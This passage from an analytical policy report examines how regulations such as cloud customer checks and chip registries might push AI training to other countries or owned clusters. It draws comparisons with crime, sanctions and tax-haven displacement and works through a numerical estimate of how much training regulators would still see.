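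The alternatives are growing, however. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. Its 117 data centres have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, although much of that is not yet in use and only part would serve AI chips. A cluster of 25,000 H100s needs 35 megawatts. If Chinese customers withdraw, the owners of half-empty buildings will want tenants, and a lawful developer could move in without waiting years for construction.

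American control over chips would limit such a move mainly for developers that are not American. A French company would now need a US licence to install its own Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but an American company would not, as long as the exporter filed its reports. The US government could presumably attach conditions to this exemption if American companies began using it to avoid domestic rules. Some of the foreign capacity also belongs to American companies, which the government can regulate. Tan reports that the largest American cloud providers are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so a customer who left an American data centre might end up renting from Microsoft or Google abroad. If a customer check applied to American providers wherever they operated, that customer would still be checked.

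Staff are less of an obstacle to moving training abroad than to moving a factory. Researchers in San Francisco can run a cluster in Johor over the internet, and the site needs only technicians. Moving the company is far harder, because its researchers have homes, families and offers from competitors nearby. A rule that applies to any company headquartered in a country is therefore harder to escape than one that applies to chips in that country.

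### Rules that apply where a model is sold

A government can also regulate the sale of models, which makes the place of training irrelevant. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer that moves its training from Frankfurt to Johor still has the same duties if it wants European customers. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

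Climate economists have modelled a similar idea, the border adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. A company gains less by moving when its products face the same charge at the border. In the studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border adjustments reduced average leakage from 14 to 6 percent.

The comparison makes the AI Act look easier to enforce than it is. Customs officers can see a shipment of cement and estimate its emissions from the type of product. European officials have to rely largely on the developer's own figures for how much computation it used, and those figures are harder to check when the training happens abroad.

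Sales rules also miss models that nobody sells, such as one a company trains for its own research or a government trains for its military. Regulators who worry about dangerous models would want to know about these, and a cloud provider's records might be the only sign that they exist.

Developers can respond to regulation by withdrawing from a market instead of moving their training. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer in the EU new Llama models that handled both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation there. Withdrawing did not require Meta to change where it trained its models, though the dispute was mainly about privacy.

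### Threats to leave

There is no documented case of a developer moving a training run to another country to escape AI safety rules. Companies have sometimes suggested that they or others might leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

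In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because it covered any developer that did business in California. The governor vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

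The absence of relocation cases is only modest evidence that developers will stay, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and companies plan data centres years in advance. A developer that disliked a country's rules would probably keep its working sites there and build its next one elsewhere. The rules' influence would be hard to detect, because the developer would probably cite electricity prices, which might also be a real reason.

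## What the cases share, and an estimate for cloud customer checks

Researchers have measured displacement rates from below 0 to nearly 1. The table below leaves out distributed training because nobody has confirmed a case of a developer spreading out its hardware to avoid a rule.

| Target of the measure | Where the activity went | Displacement rate | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime hot spots, mostly in the US | Mostly nowhere; crime nearby also fell | Below 0 | Usually months | Strong for the nearest streets, from 40 tests that Braga and colleagues pooled |
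| High-crime streets in Bogotá | Perhaps to nearby streets | Too uncertain to state | 8 months | Large randomised trial by Blattman and colleagues, but imprecise |
| Fixed drink-driving checkpoints, Rajasthan | Probably to other roads | Not measured | Not measured | Randomised, but without a count of diverted drivers |
| Cars with advertised trackers, Mexico | Same models in other states | 0.18 | About 3 years | Good for those models, weak for other cars |
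| Methamphetamine ingredients, US, 1995 | Forms of the chemical outside the law | Low at first, later near 1 | 4 to 18 months | Good on timing, but a single episode |
| Cold medicine in US pharmacies | Imports, largely from Mexico | Probably near 1 | No clear shortage at any point | Drug tests could miss a moderate fall |
| Iranian exports to the West | Other countries | 0.66 | Up to 3 years | Complete customs records, which Haidar compared before and after |
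| Western exports to Russia | Third countries and other brands | 0.08 to 0.6 | First routes in 2 to 4 months | Good data, but the answer depends on which routes count |
| Tax treaties with single havens | Other havens | About 0.8 | About 2 years | Wide margin of error |
| Automatic bank reporting | Property, perhaps American banks | 0.09 to 0.25 for property alone | About 3 years | Fair; researchers had to predict many prices |
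| Chip sales to China | Smuggling and rented chips abroad | About 0.4 (0.27 to 0.72) | Over a year before large-scale smuggling | Rough; depends on what China would have bought |
| Carbon price on French factories | No detectable movement | About 0 | 8 years | Good comparison, but permits were cheap |

These rates aren't on the same scale. The Iranian one is based on dollars and the Mexican one on stolen cars, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.4 means little, though one as large as 0.8 to 0.1 probably reflects a real difference.

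A high rate also doesn't prove that a measure failed. Iran's total non-oil exports rose after the sanctions, but its exporters had to accept lower prices. The Economic Research Forum's *Effectiveness of export sanctions* (2017) concludes that such sanctions work better for putting pressure on exporters than for reducing exports.

### Why some activity moves and some does not

A good substitute makes moving worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that activity will move. An account in Cyprus served the same purpose as one in Guernsey, and after the early tax treaties about 80 percent of the money that left one haven seems to have reached another. The next street corner is also a good substitute for the one the police are watching, yet crime around American hot spots usually fell.

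The cost of moving explains why large Iranian exporters recovered 86 percent of their lost sales and small ones only 16 percent. It doesn't explain chip smuggling well, because Chinese buyers paid up to twice the list price and still bought hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Cost seems to prevent a move only when it is large compared with what the activity is worth.

Russia's weapons makers badly wanted their components, and imports of those components did not detectably fall, while other sanctioned imports did. Motive may also explain why results differed by type of crime in Bogotá, where property crime appeared to move but Blattman and colleagues found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5 percent across the city. Tax evaders fit this explanation less well, since most left their deposits where they were after the first treaties. A strong reason to hide matters less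 when people don't expect anyone to look.

Predictable monitoring is easier to avoid, as the drivers in Rajasthan found. The Common Reporting Standard, under which banks report on foreign customers automatically, is very predictable, because anyone can look up its members, its start dates and the assets it covers. Yet although property is the best-documented gap in the standard, researchers have traced no more than a quarter of the money that left havens into it.

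Bank reporting most clearly supports the idea that displacement depends on how many alternatives a rule covers. Treaties with one haven at a time moved money to other havens, while a standard that most havens joined reduced deposits across them. Mexico's car trackers don't fit this pattern. They protected a few models in four states, so thieves had plenty of other cars to steal, yet measured displacement was only 0.18.

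With a dozen cases and five explanations, an analyst could make almost any theory fit. Most plausibly, displacement is large when people expect to lose something serious by staying and the rule leaves open an alternative they can afford. French factories had little to lose under a low carbon price, while Russian weapons makers had a great deal to lose and found traders in third countries willing to supply them. Predictability seems to matter less, since a public rule with few gaps can still be hard to avoid.

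### How computing differs

AI computing power is easier to oversee than street crime or the drug trade, partly because it has few owners and even fewer suppliers. Epoch AI finds that the five largest American owners held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Nvidia supplied most of the computing power that all of them except Google own, so officials could learn a lot from one company's sales records.

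The equipment is also expensive and slow to install. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That would pay for nine or ten of the 25,000-chip clusters priced earlier. A company of this size could clearly raise the money to leave the cloud if it had a reason to, but it would need years of construction first.

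Other features work against oversight, and state backing is probably the most important. Unlike car thieves, Chinese developers have a government behind them, and it has pushed them towards renting and buying abroad. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officers received orders to block imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, just after Washington had cleared it for sale, and that Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

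The stakes are also unusually high. A developer that expects a model to earn billions, or a government that thinks its security depends on one, will pay a premium that would bankrupt an ordinary smuggler.

A slower problem is that developers are learning to build equally capable models with less computing power. Ansari quotes Sastry and colleagues' view that this makes computing "somewhat less governable" every year. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it, so a customer who cannot train a large model may be able to download one and modify it without reaching any computation threshold. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for long.

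### An estimate of coverage

This estimate starts with 100 units of training above a reporting threshold. Nobody publishes how much of that training runs on owned or rented machines, but estimates of computing power give a rough guide. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and both rented almost all of their computing power. Google and Meta owned roughly 6.7 million, about a third of the world total, but their leading AI labs may have used less than half of that. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies used about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad.

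If the Google and Meta labs used exactly half, owners had 47 percent of this computing power, OpenAI and Anthropic had 38 percent, and Chinese customers had 15 percent. These figures include running models for users as well as training, and leave out several developers. A reasonable split for training is:

- 45 units on clusters that developers already own
- 45 units on chips rented by developers with little reason to hide (ordinary renters)
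- 10 units on chips rented by customers whom providers would have to refuse

The last group is smaller than 15 because many of the Chinese clusters run models for users or are too small for a large training run. Before anyone reacts to the check, 55 of the 100 units are in the cloud, so coverage is 55 percent.

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. All large cloud providers apply the check, including those abroad, so nobody can avoid it by switching clouds.
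2. Providers turn away every customer they are supposed to, and none returns through a shell company.
3. Ordinary renters who leave all continue training elsewhere. Their displacement rate is therefore 1, and the uncertainty is about how many leave.
4. Training on owned clusters stays where it is.
5. The total demand for training does not change for other reasons.

The share of ordinary renters who leave is 0 in the low case, 5 percent in the middle case and 20 percent in the high case. The high figure is about the share that tax evaders withdrew after the first treaties, and evaders had far more to lose than most cloud customers. For refused customers, the displacement rate is 0.2 in the low case, 0.4 in the middle case and 0.9 in the high case. These rates are close to those for the Mexican car thefts, the chip controls and the large Iranian exporters, respectively.

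| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renters who leave | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Displacement rate of refused customers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Units still in the cloud | 45 | 42.75 | 36 |
| Units on clusters already owned | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Units that move out of sight | 2 | 6.25 | 18 |
| Total units | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| **Coverage after the check** | **49%** | **45%** | **36%** |
| Overall displacement rate | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

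In the high case, 18 of the 19 units that leave the cloud reappear elsewhere, but the regulator still has records on 36 units.

Coverage falls below 55 percent even in the low case, because a customer that providers refuse no longer appears in their records. ChinaTalk argues that officials should be able to see into cloud providers' operations even if they don't obstruct them, because otherwise nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies use. If providers only recorded the customers they would otherwise refuse, and half of those customers stayed while the rest moved elsewhere, middle-case coverage would be 48 percent instead of 45. It would include 5 units from the customers who worry officials most, but none of the 10 units would stop.

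### The assumption that matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, and leaving the rest at their middle values, gives these results:

| Assumption | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Training on clusters already owned | 30 to 60 units | 61% to 30% |
| Training by refused customers | 5 to 20 units | 49% to 38% |
| Ordinary renters who leave | 0 to 20% | 48% to 38% |
| Displacement rate of refused customers | 0.2 to 0.9 | 46% to 43% |

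(In the first two rows, the group of ordinary renters grows or shrinks to keep the starting total at 100.)

The displacement rate of refused customers, which gets most of the attention in debates about evasion, changes coverage by only 3 percentage points. The amount of training on owned clusters, which was never in the cloud, changes it by 30 points. Both ends of the range for owned clusters are believable. If the labs at Google and Meta used only a quarter of their parent companies' chips, owners would have about 31 percent of the computing power in the comparison above. If they used half, and the comparison also included the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, owners would have 58 percent.

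Ownership could also grow for reasons unrelated to oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing power, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If ordinary renters moved a third of their training to their own hardware to save money, coverage in the middle case would fall from 45 to 30 percent.

### Adding chips and large sites

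Registering chips and large sites would address the most important gap. Ansari rates both a chip registry and customer checks as near-term measures, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

Assume that registration reveals 90 percent of the training on clusters owned by established developers, including those who leave the cloud. Refused customers will try harder to hide, so assume that it reveals only a quarter of theirs, the same share of chip smuggling that Epoch AI assumes someone detects. In the middle case, the regulator then covers:

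- 42.75 units in the cloud
- 42.5 units on owned clusters (90 percent of 47.25)
- 1 unit from refused customers (25 percent of 4)

That is about 86 of the 94 remaining units, or 92 percent. A register kept only by the United States would cover less. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The third row below assumes that owned clusters are split between countries in the same way and that all refused customers train abroad.

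| What the regulator watches | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers only | 49% | 45% | 36% |
| Cloud customers, plus chips and large sites worldwide | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| Cloud customers, plus chips and large sites in the United States | 81% | 78% | 72% |

The American register is the realistic version, because China will not report its chips to a foreign regulator. It would still add at least 32 percentage points of coverage in every case. Adding a register also reduces the coverage lost when more customers leave. From the low case to the high one, coverage falls by 13 points with a cloud check alone but by about 6 when worldwide registration is added, because most of those who leave go to clusters that the regulator can find.

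Registration would also reduce the incentive to leave the cloud, because an ordinary renter would gain little privacy by building a cluster it had to register.

The percentages treat both kinds of monitoring as equally informative, which flatters registration, because a register does not reveal what the chips are doing.

Chips sold before registration began would be missing too, but that gap would shrink quickly. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If that continued and every new sale were registered, the older chips would make up only about a sixth of the total after two years. The same growth would mean that whoever runs the register had to process more than six times as many sales by then.

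### Whether partial monitoring is worse than none

In the middle case, refused customers run four units elsewhere, and three of those units stay hidden even with worldwide registration. Critics can therefore argue that partial monitoring is worse than none, because it records thousands of harmless chip-hours while driving the most dangerous users to places where nobody can see them.

This would be true if dangerous training did more harm after moving than it would have done in the cloud. Displacement alone does not guarantee that, because some of the training stops. For refused customers as a group, the check increases the danger only if:

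displacement rate × danger of each unit after moving ÷ danger of each unit before > 1

At the middle rate of 0.4, each unit that moves would have to become more than 2.5 times as dangerous. That seems unlikely in most cases, since the same people are training the same kind of model with worse equipment. At the high rate of 0.9, an increase in danger of just over 11 percent would be enough, and a move to a badly secured site might well cause that. The objection therefore gets stronger as the alternatives available to refused customers improve.

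It is also stronger if the government could already see these customers in the cloud, as American intelligence agencies can when foreigners rent from American providers. A new rule that drove such a customer from Virginia to smuggled chips in China would deprive the agencies of a source of intelligence, but only if they had already noticed the customer.

If a company asks for 25,000 chips and withdraws when the provider asks who owns it, the provider has still learned that the company wants to train something large. The government could require providers to report abandoned applications as well as completed ones. Professional evaders would learn not to apply, but the reports would still identify others.

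How well a control works also depends on whom it is meant to stop. Ansari divides the adversaries of hardware controls into commercial companies, well-funded groups without state backing, and states. Against the first two, a control only has to make evasion cost more than compliance. Against a state, it should at least leave evidence of evasion. By these standards, a cloud check works well against an ordinary company and seriously hinders a criminal group that cannot afford its own cluster. It would do little to stop a state, which can buy or make its own chips, though a chip register might show that some were missing.

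The critics have a stronger argument about complacency. Ansari warns that oversight that fails in practice could create "a false sense of security" and delay better methods. Under a cloud check alone, the regulator in the middle case sees about 43 units of training and misses 51. If officials found nothing alarming in the providers' records, they would have learned almost nothing about those 51 units, which would include all the training by customers that providers had refused.
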